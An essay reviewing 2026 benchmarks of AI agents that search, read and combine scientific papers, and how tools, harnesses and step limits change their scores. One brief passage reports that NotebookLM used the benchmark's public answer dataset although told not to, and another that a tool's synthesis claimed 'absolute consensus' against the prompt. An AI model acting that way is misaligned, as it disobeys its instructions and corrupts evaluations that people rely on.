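PaperMind, by Zhao and colleagues, covers seven fields, from agriculture to physics, and has four kinds of task. In the first two, a model receives a figure or table with the paper's introduction, and writes either a caption or a paragraph that interprets the results. In the third, it answers questions that peer reviewers asked about computer science papers, with the authors' replies as reference answers. In the fourth, it answers "cross-source" questions, for which it gets one paper and has to find other information with tools.

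Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the cross-source questions, and people revised them. The model picked a statement with an unexplained term, looked for more information about the term, and wrote a question that draws on both. The extra information could come from a cited paper, a site such as Wikipedia, or another part of the same paper, so a cross-source question does not always require cross-document integration.

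An LLM judge rates the answers on a five-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on all four tasks, with 2.99 on cross-source questions, 2.64 on reviewers' questions, 2.39 on captions and 2.25 on interpretation. It may have had an advantage on the questions it wrote, but it also led on captions and interpretation, where the reference answers come from the original papers.

When Zhao and colleagues supplied the outside information for the cross-source questions, Gemini's rating rose from 2.99 to 3.75, so finding the information was part of the difficulty, but not all of it. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, improved only from 2.45 to 2.68. Gemini's reported average F1 also rose, but this must be a mistake, because its F1 scores for the seven fields average 0.21, down from 0.35 without the extra information.

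Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 103 tasks for *SciExplore*, covering more than ten fields. They kept only tasks that annotators with a search engine could not solve in ten minutes. Only two of the four task types, with 32 tasks between them, require several papers.

| Task | Tasks | Papers needed | OpenAI Deep Research | Gemini 3 Pro, no search | Gemini 3 Pro, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
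| Find a fact by moving through scientific databases | 39 | None | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.3% |
| Identify a paper from a vague description | 32 | One | 43.8% | 12.5% | 53.1% |
| Restore the missing citations in a paragraph | 14 | Several | 59.9% | 13.7% | 49.4% |
| Fill in a table that compares studies | 18 | Many | 30.1% of cells | 16.2% of cells | 23.5% of cells |

Tang and colleagues report the highest overall score, 49.39%, for OpenAI Deep Research. They weight the first two task types at 0.2 each and the last two at 0.3 each, but applying those weights to the system's scores in the table gives 40.4%. The scores for each task are therefore more useful than the overall score.

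Without search, Gemini 3 Pro rarely identified papers or citations, so those tasks require search, at least for this model. Search added only seven points on the comparison tables. A table needs many papers, so an agent that finds only a few can fill only a few rows. Getting a whole row right was even harder, and OpenAI Deep Research did so for 18.6% of rows.

### Collecting facts about a gene

FlyBase is a database of fruit fly genetics. Its curators read papers and record what each gene does, where in the body it is active and what other names it has had. *FLYAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives agents this job for 100 genes, with 16,898 full-text papers to search.

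The reference answers are 1,479 facts from FlyBase, about 15 per gene. For facts about functions and locations, GPT-5 checked that the text of at least one paper cited by the curators supports each fact. One paper is usually enough for any single fact, but a gene's full record can draw on dozens. FlyAOC mainly tests whether an agent can collect facts from many papers. It rarely requires a calculation that depends on two papers, like the one in the wheat example.

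The score is recall, the share of reference facts that the agent recovers, with partial credit for related terms. If *G* is the set of reference facts for a gene, the score is

recall = Σ<sub>*g*</sub> max<sub>*p*</sub> *s*(*g*, *p*) / |*G*|,

where *g* runs over the reference facts and *p* over the agent's highest-ranked predictions, up to a fixed number. The similarity *s* is 1 for an exact match and lower for terms that are further apart in the standard vocabulary. If an agent matches one of two facts exactly and its best prediction for the other has a similarity of 0.6, its recall is 0.8. Names must match exactly.

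GPT-5 had the best average, 57.3%. GPT-5-mini scored 56.5% for about a fifteenth of the cost, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The table shows how GPT-5-mini's recall depended on the number of papers it could read for each gene.

| Facts | From memory | 1 paper | 16 papers | 32 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 49.6% | 37.5% | 53.6% | 45.0% |
| Locations | 39.7% | 40.9% | 58.5% | 50.7% |
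| Other names | 37.4% | 39.4% | 57.3% | 48.1% |

The memory column is a control condition. Papers helped a great deal with locations and names but little with functions, many of which the model already knew. The gain on functions may not be due to the papers at all, because the runs with papers used several cooperating agents while the memory run used one. When Zhang and colleagues gave that single agent 16 papers, it scored 47.6% on functions, slightly below its score from memory.

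Increasing the number of papers from 16 to 32 lowered recall by eight or nine points. The extra papers are probably less relevant and add text to sort through. Zhao and colleagues found a similar but smaller drop on PaperMind's cross-source questions, where raising the limit on tool calls from four to six improved scores but raising it from eight to ten slightly lowered them.

### A review of 102 articles

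The Spanish plume is a weather pattern that can bring severe thunderstorms to western Europe. In 2025, Schultz and colleagues published a review based on 102 articles that contain the phrase. Of these, 18 discuss the plume substantially and 84 mention it in passing. In the summer of 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues used the review as a benchmark for AI tools.

The first task for five tools was to find as many of the articles as possible. OpenAI's Codex found the most, with 42, followed by ChatGPT Deep Research with 40. Claude Code found 15, and the web version of Claude found 7. Gemini Deep Research reported 35 articles but named only 16, so its true total may be higher than 16. Together the tools found 57.

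Codex and Claude Code found many more articles when they repeated the search after one of the researchers had logged in to a university library. Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code from 15 to 79. Many articles had been inaccessible before the login. For example, the American Meteorological Society's website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles, while Codex found eight. Some older articles are online only as scanned images, so a search for the phrase misses them. Web of Science, a subscription database, searches titles, abstracts and keywords but not the body of an article. It returned 11 results for the phrase, compared with 183 from Google Scholar.

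An agent with web access may also find the answers to the test. Google's NotebookLM used the review's public dataset in its search although it was told not to, and the researchers excluded the result.

In the second step, Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM received all 102 articles and filled in a database with one row for each. All three correctly classified the 18 substantial articles, but Codex also classified 79% of the passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. Codex put 84 of the 102 articles in the substantial group, so its perfect score on the 18 is weak evidence that it can tell them from passing mentions. The classification is partly a matter of judgment, and another expert might have classified some articles differently, but probably not most of them.

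The tools were much better at copying text. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code matched the articles word for word, while NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101.

The same three tools then wrote syntheses of the literature on ten themes. Two experts, including the original review's lead author, rated the syntheses from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. Both rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight. Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the tools offered little insight, but this rests mainly on the other expert's insight scores, which ranged from 2.3 to 2.5. The lead author's ranged from 3.2 to 4.2, with the highest for Claude Code. Nobody rated the human-written review this way for comparison.

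All three tools overstated the agreement in the literature. One synthesis included a claim of "absolute consensus", although the prompt prohibited such claims without evidence. Another described the plume as a warm, moist layer, an error that also appears in several of the 102 articles. The original 1968 definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. To avoid the error, the tool would have had to detect the conflict between its sources and decide which to trust.

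### Finding, reading or combining

Finding the required material was a major problem in every task that needed many papers. The table shows how much of it some of the systems found.

| Study | System | What it had to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | OpenAI Deep Research | The entries that head the rows of a comparison table | 30% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, 16 papers per gene | The papers that curators cited | 41% |
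| Al Kalbani and colleagues | Codex, no library login | 102 articles | 41% |
| Al Kalbani and colleagues | Codex, with library login | 102 articles | 80% |

The 30% figure is doubtful, because Tang and colleagues elsewhere say only that the best system found fewer than 60% of the entries. Even at 60%, two in five rows would be missing. Missing a paper matters less in FlyAOC, where GPT-5-mini found 41% of the cited papers but recovered more than half of the facts, because it could often get a fact from memory or another paper, or earn partial credit.

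Sahakyan, Khachatryan and colleagues (2026), in *AstroGenesis*, tested a literature search for astrophysicists. The search put at least one relevant paper in its top five results for 79.2% of the questions that may need several papers and 76.6% of those about a single paper. The first group looks slightly easier because finding any one of several papers counts as a success. The 79.2% figure does not measure how often the search found all the papers needed.

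When the papers are easy to access, more of the failures come from misreading them. Xiong and colleagues had experts examine 40 of Grok 4's failures on PaperScope. The agent had the right paper but misread a figure or table in 15 cases, made a calculation or inference error in nine, failed to find the right paper in eight, and guessed in six. In the other two, it lost information because the combined text was too long.

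Agents also misread text. In one SciExplore task, an agent had to list the sample sizes of studies that stimulated the brain with a weak electric current. It opened the right paper but entered 20, the number in the abstract, although the paper later states that only 18 people finished the experiment. In FlyAOC, GPT-5-mini missed 34% of molecular functions, which papers often state directly, and 50% of biological processes, which readers often have to infer from experiments.

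*EpiBench* classifies each failed episode by its first error, so an agent that never opens the right paper cannot be counted as misreading it. A better agent can therefore have a larger share of reading errors, because it finds more of the papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's most common failure was not finding the right paper. GPT-5.2 was better at finding papers, and more of its failures came from misread figures, faulty reasoning and evidence it had collected but did not reuse correctly.

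Reading papers can also improve an agent's search. One FlyAOC agent working on the fruit fly gene *bsf* learned from a paper that the mammalian version is called LRPPRC. It searched for that name and found two papers that support four more of the reference facts.

The evidence about combining information from several papers is weaker. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 28 points on the final questions in *EpiBench*, but it had also lost access to its tools. In the test of literature reviews, the prompt penalized unsupported claims and did not reward interpretation, which may have made the syntheses more cautious than necessary. How much combining matters also depends on the task. Calculating the percentage is easy once an agent has both wheat yields, whereas a literature review requires it to weigh dozens of papers that use the same term differently.

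### Effects of design and of older models

Across the studies, supplying the papers helped but did not solve the task, as in PaperScope and PaperMind. In the test of literature reviews, the tools misjudged many passing mentions even when given every article. The largest source of failure differed between studies, and much of that difference is due to design. PaperScope's agents searched only 202 papers for answers that depend on figures, so reading errors were likely to dominate. SciExplore's tables and the review of 102 articles required nearly complete searches of the open literature.

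The age of the models also matters. *EpiBench* provides the best evidence for this because all its models used the same tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 14.7% of episodes, while the newer GPT-5.2 completed 39.6%. Age is not the whole explanation, however, because Grok 4.1 is also newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro and completed only 9.8%.

PaperMind's results are the most dated because they come from models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhao and colleagues found that stopping after too few steps was the most common failure on reviewers' questions, at 77%. That figure is for Qwen3-VL-4B, which has only about four billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about larger agents.

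The newest models in the five benchmarks, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are older than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which Codex and Claude Code used in the test of literature reviews. Some of the failures in the benchmarks may therefore have become less common. A better model may read scanned pages or search more persistently, but opening an article behind a paywall still requires a subscription.

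## 2026: how tools and the surrounding software change a score

The benchmarks that require several papers differ in their questions, tools and models, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. Other studies give the same model the same questions and change only its tools or harness. Few of their questions are about research papers, but the results show how much an agent's score depends on the software around the model.

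### The same questions with and without a simulator

PHREEQC is a program that calculates the chemistry of water, such as which minerals dissolve in it. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) derives 200 multiple-choice questions from 21 simulation problems that experts wrote and checked. The agent has at most 24 steps to write an input file, run the program, find a number in the output and pick one of four options.

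The models also answered without the simulator, once immediately and once after reasoning step by step. With the simulator, they saw its output in one of two forms. The raw form is the text itself, cut off after 100,000 characters. The outline form lists the section headings with their line numbers, and the agent chooses which lines to read.

| Model | Immediate answer | After reasoning | Simulator, outline | Simulator, raw text |
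|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 38.0% | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 43.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 35.0% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 35.0% | 54.0% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.5% | 40.5% | 23.5% | 47.0% |

Always choosing option A would score 31.5%, so the models had little relevant knowledge without the simulator. With the outline, the first five gained between 15 and 41.5 points over their better score without tools. Extra reasoning does not explain these gains, because Sonnet 4.6's score rose by only six points when it reasoned first, although it wrote 140 times as much text. In CharXiv, extra reasoning could still explain the difference between scores with and without tools.

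### How an average can hide lost answers

Suppose a model answers questions 1 to 4 of a ten-question test correctly without tools, and questions 3 to 9 correctly with a tool. Its score rises from 40% to 70% because it gains five correct answers and loses two.

Zhang and colleagues counted how many correct answers five models kept, lost and gained when they used the simulator and outline instead of answering immediately. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how many correct answers a model would lose if being right without the simulator had no bearing on being right with it.

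| Model | Right without simulator | Kept | Lost | Gained | Right with simulator | Losses expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84 | 70 | 14 | 97 | 167 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 64 | 10 | 104 | 168 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 35 | 19 | 110 | 145 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 31 | 24 | 77 | 108 | 25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78 | 46 | 32 | 62 | 108 | 36 |

GPT-5.1, for example, answered 78 questions correctly without the simulator but got 32 of them wrong with it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that using the tool made the model fail questions it already had the ability to answer. But GPT-5.1 got 92 of all 200 questions (46%) wrong with the simulator, and at that rate it would have missed about 36 of the 78. It did no worse on the questions it had previously answered correctly than on the rest, and the same is roughly true of the other models, so many of the lost answers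 were probably lucky guesses. Without the simulator, Sonnet 4.6 chose option C for 101 questions, although C is correct for only 48.

Chance also affects the runs with the simulator. The program always gives the same output for the same input, but the model may write a different input each time. Over four runs with the outline, GPT-5.1 was always right on 42 questions, always wrong on 40, and inconsistent on the other 118. If researchers compare one run without a tool to one run with it, many of those 118 will count as gained or lost. To find real losses, they would have to run both conditions several times and look for questions that the model reliably gets right alone and reliably gets wrong with the tool.

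### Changing how the output looks

The three strongest models scored about the same whether the output was an outline or raw text, and the outline cut their input by 11% to 57%. GPT-5.2 scored 7.5 points lower with the outline, and GPT-5.1 scored 9.5 points lower.

Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than it did without tools when it received the simulator's output as raw text, but well below that when it received an outline. With the outline, it typically made nine requests to read parts of a file and ran out of steps on 117 questions, compared with two requests and 57 questions with the raw text. When it submitted a readable answer, it was right more than 90% of the time in both conditions. The questions it finished were probably easier, but most of the 23.5-point difference came from unfinished questions rather than wrong answers.

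### Changing the harness

Zhang and colleagues also gave 50 of the questions to two models in different harnesses: their own, with the outline, and the coding agent sold by the model's developer.

| Model | Researchers' harness | Developer's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80% | 60% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 86% (Codex) |

Sonnet 4.6 did better than GPT-5.4 in the researchers' harness but much worse in the developers' harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code did not finish 10 of the 20 questions it failed. It reached its 20-turn limit on six and a ten-minute time limit on four. Codex had the same time limit but no turn limit. Codex also ran GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort, while the researchers' harness left that setting at its default, so the harness may not account for all of GPT-5.4's gain. With only 50 questions, each score has a standard error of five to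 seven points.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs by 0.267 between the harnesses that come with the benchmark. A model's score in one harness may therefore be a poor guide to its score in another.

### Longer tasks in SciAgentGym

GPT-5 gained nine points from tools on SciAgentGym, an environment with 1,780 tools for physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Its test set has 259 tasks made up of 1,134 smaller questions, and an agent passes a task only if it answers every part correctly. Shen and colleagues started with about 5,000 tasks from five older benchmarks. They discarded tasks that four leading models got right more than half the time on average, then kept only those for which a complete sequence of tool calls ran successfully.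 The agent sees only the tools relevant to its task, so the benchmark does not test whether it can choose among all 1,780.

Across 19 models, tools raised the average score from 23.3% to 28.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 gained the most, 13.5 points, and two models did slightly worse with tools. Scores with tools fell steeply as tasks got longer.

| Steps in the reference solution | Tasks | Average of 19 models | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
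|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 54 | 47.4% | 58.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 to 7 | 126 | 28.0% | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| 8 or more | 79 | 16.4% | 34.6% | 20.3% |

Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to reason coherently over long tasks. But accumulated errors would produce a similar fall even if the individual steps got no harder as a task went on. A score of 47.4% on three-step tasks implies a success rate of about 78% per step. At that rate, a model would complete eight steps about 14% of the time, slightly below the 16.4% that the models averaged on the longest tasks. The longer tasks may also involve harder science. Scores without tools for each task length would help to show whether they do.

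The analysis of 6,617 errors is stronger evidence that models are weak at using tools. After a failed call, the typical model changed its next action only 32.9% of the time. Retrying the same tool with different inputs worked in 6.6% of cases, and switching to another tool or approach worked in 15.3%. In one mechanics problem, a small model repeated the same stress calculation until it reached the 50-round limit.

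Making more tool calls was not associated with better results. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.6 calls per task and passed 23.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5 averaged 3.4 calls and passed 41.3%. Since 79% of the tasks have four or more steps, GPT-5 must have done many steps without a tool.

One published example also casts some doubt on the scoring. The task is to find the load a frame of steel rods can bear, first in one direction and then in the opposite one. The reference answers are 189.6 and 68.9 kilonewtons. The model gave 68.9 for the first direction and 194.9 for the second, and its answer counted as correct.

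### Specialized tools compared with web search

*InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares web search with specialized tools on 621 questions, only 83 of which are about medicine or biology. Its 77 tools include medical databases, financial data feeds and map services. One question describes a clinical trial of a skin bacterium, with a site north of a certain highway in Chicago, and the answer is the trial's registration number.

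| Category | Questions | GPT-5, web search | GPT-5, specialized tools | GLM-4.5, web search | GLM-4.5, specialized tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and biology | 83 | 53.1% | 43.4% | 27.7% | 34.9% |
| Finance | 100 | 41.0% | 30.0% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Maps | 135 | 32.6% | 40.0% | 24.4% | 30.4% |
| Video | 100 | 36.0% | 46.0% | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Web | 100 | 29.0% | 32.0% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
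| Several categories | 103 | 41.8% | 39.8% | 14.6% | 12.6% |
| All | 621 | 38.2% | 38.6% | 20.6% | 21.5% |

The overall scores barely changed, because gains on maps and video offset losses elsewhere. Map services provide distances and routes that are hard to find on web pages. Agents made more mistakes calling the medical tools, which have many more parameters than the video tools. In finance, which has 29 tools, agents more often picked the wrong one. The differences within a category are uncertain, though. GPT-5's loss in medicine and biology amounts to about eight questions, and GLM-4.5 gained six in the same category.

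Du and colleagues conclude that agents are limited by how they use tools rather than by which tools they have. But in each single category, the specialized tools replaced web search instead of adding to it. An agent with both might have looked up background on the web and then used a database for the exact figure, as a researcher probably would.

A program kept rewriting each benchmark question until an agent with only web search could no longer answer it. GPT-5 still answered 38.2% of the finished questions with web search alone, so a question that requires a special tool for one model may not require it for another.

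Yu, Baker and colleagues likewise found in *Tooling or Not Tooling?* that their chemistry agent did not consistently beat the same models without tools.

### The case for fixed contexts

If a step limit or the layout of a tool's output can change a score by 20 points, there is a good argument for leaving tools out of a test of reading or reasoning. Fixed-context benchmarks also use far fewer tokens. Sonnet 4.6 took in about 37,000 tokens to answer all 200 PHREEQC questions without tools, and about 22 million, or 110,000 per question, with the simulator and outline. Even a full QASPER paper is rarely longer than 16,000 tokens.

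They are also easier to repeat. A model's answers may still vary from run to run, but unlike a search engine's results, an abstract or chart from 2019 is the same today.

The strongest argument for giving models a fixed context is that it isolates one skill. *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models* has 1,188 chemistry questions that require several linked facts. Models answered them without any documents, with documents from a search, and with ideal documents supplied. Search improved accuracy significantly, but the models still made reasoning errors when they had the ideal documents. The fixed context was most useful as one of several conditions, because a score with search alone would have mixed those errors with failed searches, and a score with only the supplied documents could not have shown how much the search contributed.

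### How much benchmark papers disclose

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) began with two reports whose scores differed by about ten points for nominally the same model on the same programming benchmark. The reports used different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, the researchers still could not tell which score to cite.

An audit published in May 2026 covered 12 papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight introduced agent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench for programming and WebArena for using websites. The other four introduced older tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, in which the model answers questions or writes short programs. None of the 12 is about answering questions on research papers. For each type of information, a paper scored 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

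| Information | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Version, subset and scoring program | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of each type of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

No agent paper reported the cost of running the models or identified its software environment exactly enough for others to recreate it. The agent papers scored slightly above their own average on the harness category, which applies only to agents, and without it that average would be 0.36. The category therefore doesn't pull the agent average down, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest it does. The gap comes mainly from cost, version details and failure counts.

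One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and some of the marks look inconsistent. MBPP, an older programming test, got full marks on cost for reporting the computation used in training. SWE-bench also reported training computation but got zero because it did not give the cost of running the models. Giving MBPP zero too would lower the average for the older benchmarks to 0.59, which is still well above 0.38. The audit covers only 12 papers, so it is better evidence about them than about benchmarks in general. It also measures disclosure rather than quality, so a carefully run experiment can get a low score.

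### Better searching or more searching

An agent can reach human accuracy by choosing its searches well or by making many of them. *How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections* (Borchmann, Van Landeghem et al., 2026) compares people and agents that used the same search engine. Its benchmark, MADQA, has 2,250 questions about 800 PDFs, including reports, forms and restaurant menus. About a fifth of the questions require more than one page or document. Six models that saw only the questions got 11.2% right on average, so most questions require the documents.

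The table shows results on the 500 test questions. The file-search system retrieves passages for the model instead of letting it plan its own series of searches.

| System | All questions | Several pages | Several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People given the right pages | 99.4% | 100% | 98.0% |
| People with the search engine | 82.2% | 79.6% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro agent | 82.2% | 66.8% | 73.0% |
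| Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent | 80.6% | 66.8% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Google's file search | 78.6% | 74.1% | 75.0% |

The best agent matched the people overall, but Borchmann and colleagues report that agents were about five times less efficient. They also measured whether extra effort paid off. They put the questions in order of the number of searches or other steps that each one took, and kept a running total of how far the results were above or below the average. If *y*<sub>*j*</sub> is 1 when the *j*th answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and *ȳ* is the overall accuracy, the total after *k* questions is

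*D*<sub>*k*</sub> = Σ<sub>*j* ≤ *k*</sub> (*y*<sub>*j*</sub> − *ȳ*).

The score, called the Kuiper statistic, is the highest value of *D* minus the lowest. Suppose an agent gets eight of ten questions right, so each right answer adds 0.2 to *D* and each wrong one subtracts 0.8. If the two wrong answers took the most effort, *D* climbs to 1.6 and then falls back to zero, and the statistic is 1.6. If the wrong answers come third and eighth, *D* stays between −0.4 and 0.4, and the statistic is 0.8.

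People scored 14.6 and the Gemini agent 25.8 on this statistic, which would average about 11 for 500 questions and 82.2% accuracy if effort and accuracy were unrelated. The people's result is not far above that, but Gemini's long searches clearly ended in wrong answers more often than its short ones. Hard questions take longer and fail more often, which could explain the pattern without poor planning, but people showed much less of it on the same questions with the same search engine. Together with the difference in efficiency, this suggests that the agent relied more on repeated searching than on good planning. PaperArena's agents also made many tool calls that the reference solutions did not need.

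The Gemini agent led the file-search system overall but scored lower on questions that need several pages or documents. The two systems use different search engines, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of planning, but it gives no sign that planning helped Gemini combine evidence.

More processing did not guarantee a better score either. In another harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could write code to work through the whole collection. The run used more than 270 million input tokens, cost $850 and scored 70.5%, ten points lower than with the search engine. Wasted searches matter little to someone who only needs the answers, provided they are cheap, but they matter more if the score is meant to show that an agent can plan research.

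### Making agent scores easier to interpret

Supporters of agent benchmarks can accept most of these criticisms and still object that testing without tools omits much of the job. They usually recommend publishing more about each run. Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose a small file that records the harness and its version, the tools, the step limit, the date, the cost and the number of failures of each type. They wrote additions of about 30 lines that make two existing harnesses produce the file automatically. A leaderboard could then group results by harness.

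*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that scores are comparable only if researchers fix and disclose the versions of all the software. The live web has no fixed version, so for tasks that need it, the paper recommends recording the date and every source the agent retrieved. It also recommends sharing the agent's actions and the tools' outputs so that others can check where a run failed.

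Disclosure makes differences between harnesses visible but does not remove them. A single harness for every model may suit some models better than others, as the PHREEQC results show, even though it looks fairer. Testing each model in its developer's harness compares the products people use, but is a weaker test of the models themselves. Reporting both sets of scores shows whether a ranking depends on which approach is used.

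Reporting token use can also change which system looks best. On the 50 PHREEQC questions, Codex was more accurate than the researchers' harness with GPT-5.4, but it used 273,000 input tokens for each correct answer, compared with 79,000 for the harness.

Running the same questions with and without tools is even more informative, especially if a third run supplies the right documents to show how many errors come from search. In MADQA's human tests, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 99.4% when people received the right pages, so nearly all their errors came from search.

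These controls add little to the cost of running an agent benchmark. For Sonnet 4.6, the PHREEQC run without tools used less than 0.2% as many input tokens as the run with the simulator and outline. Supplying full papers would use more tokens, but the model would need to read them only once per question.
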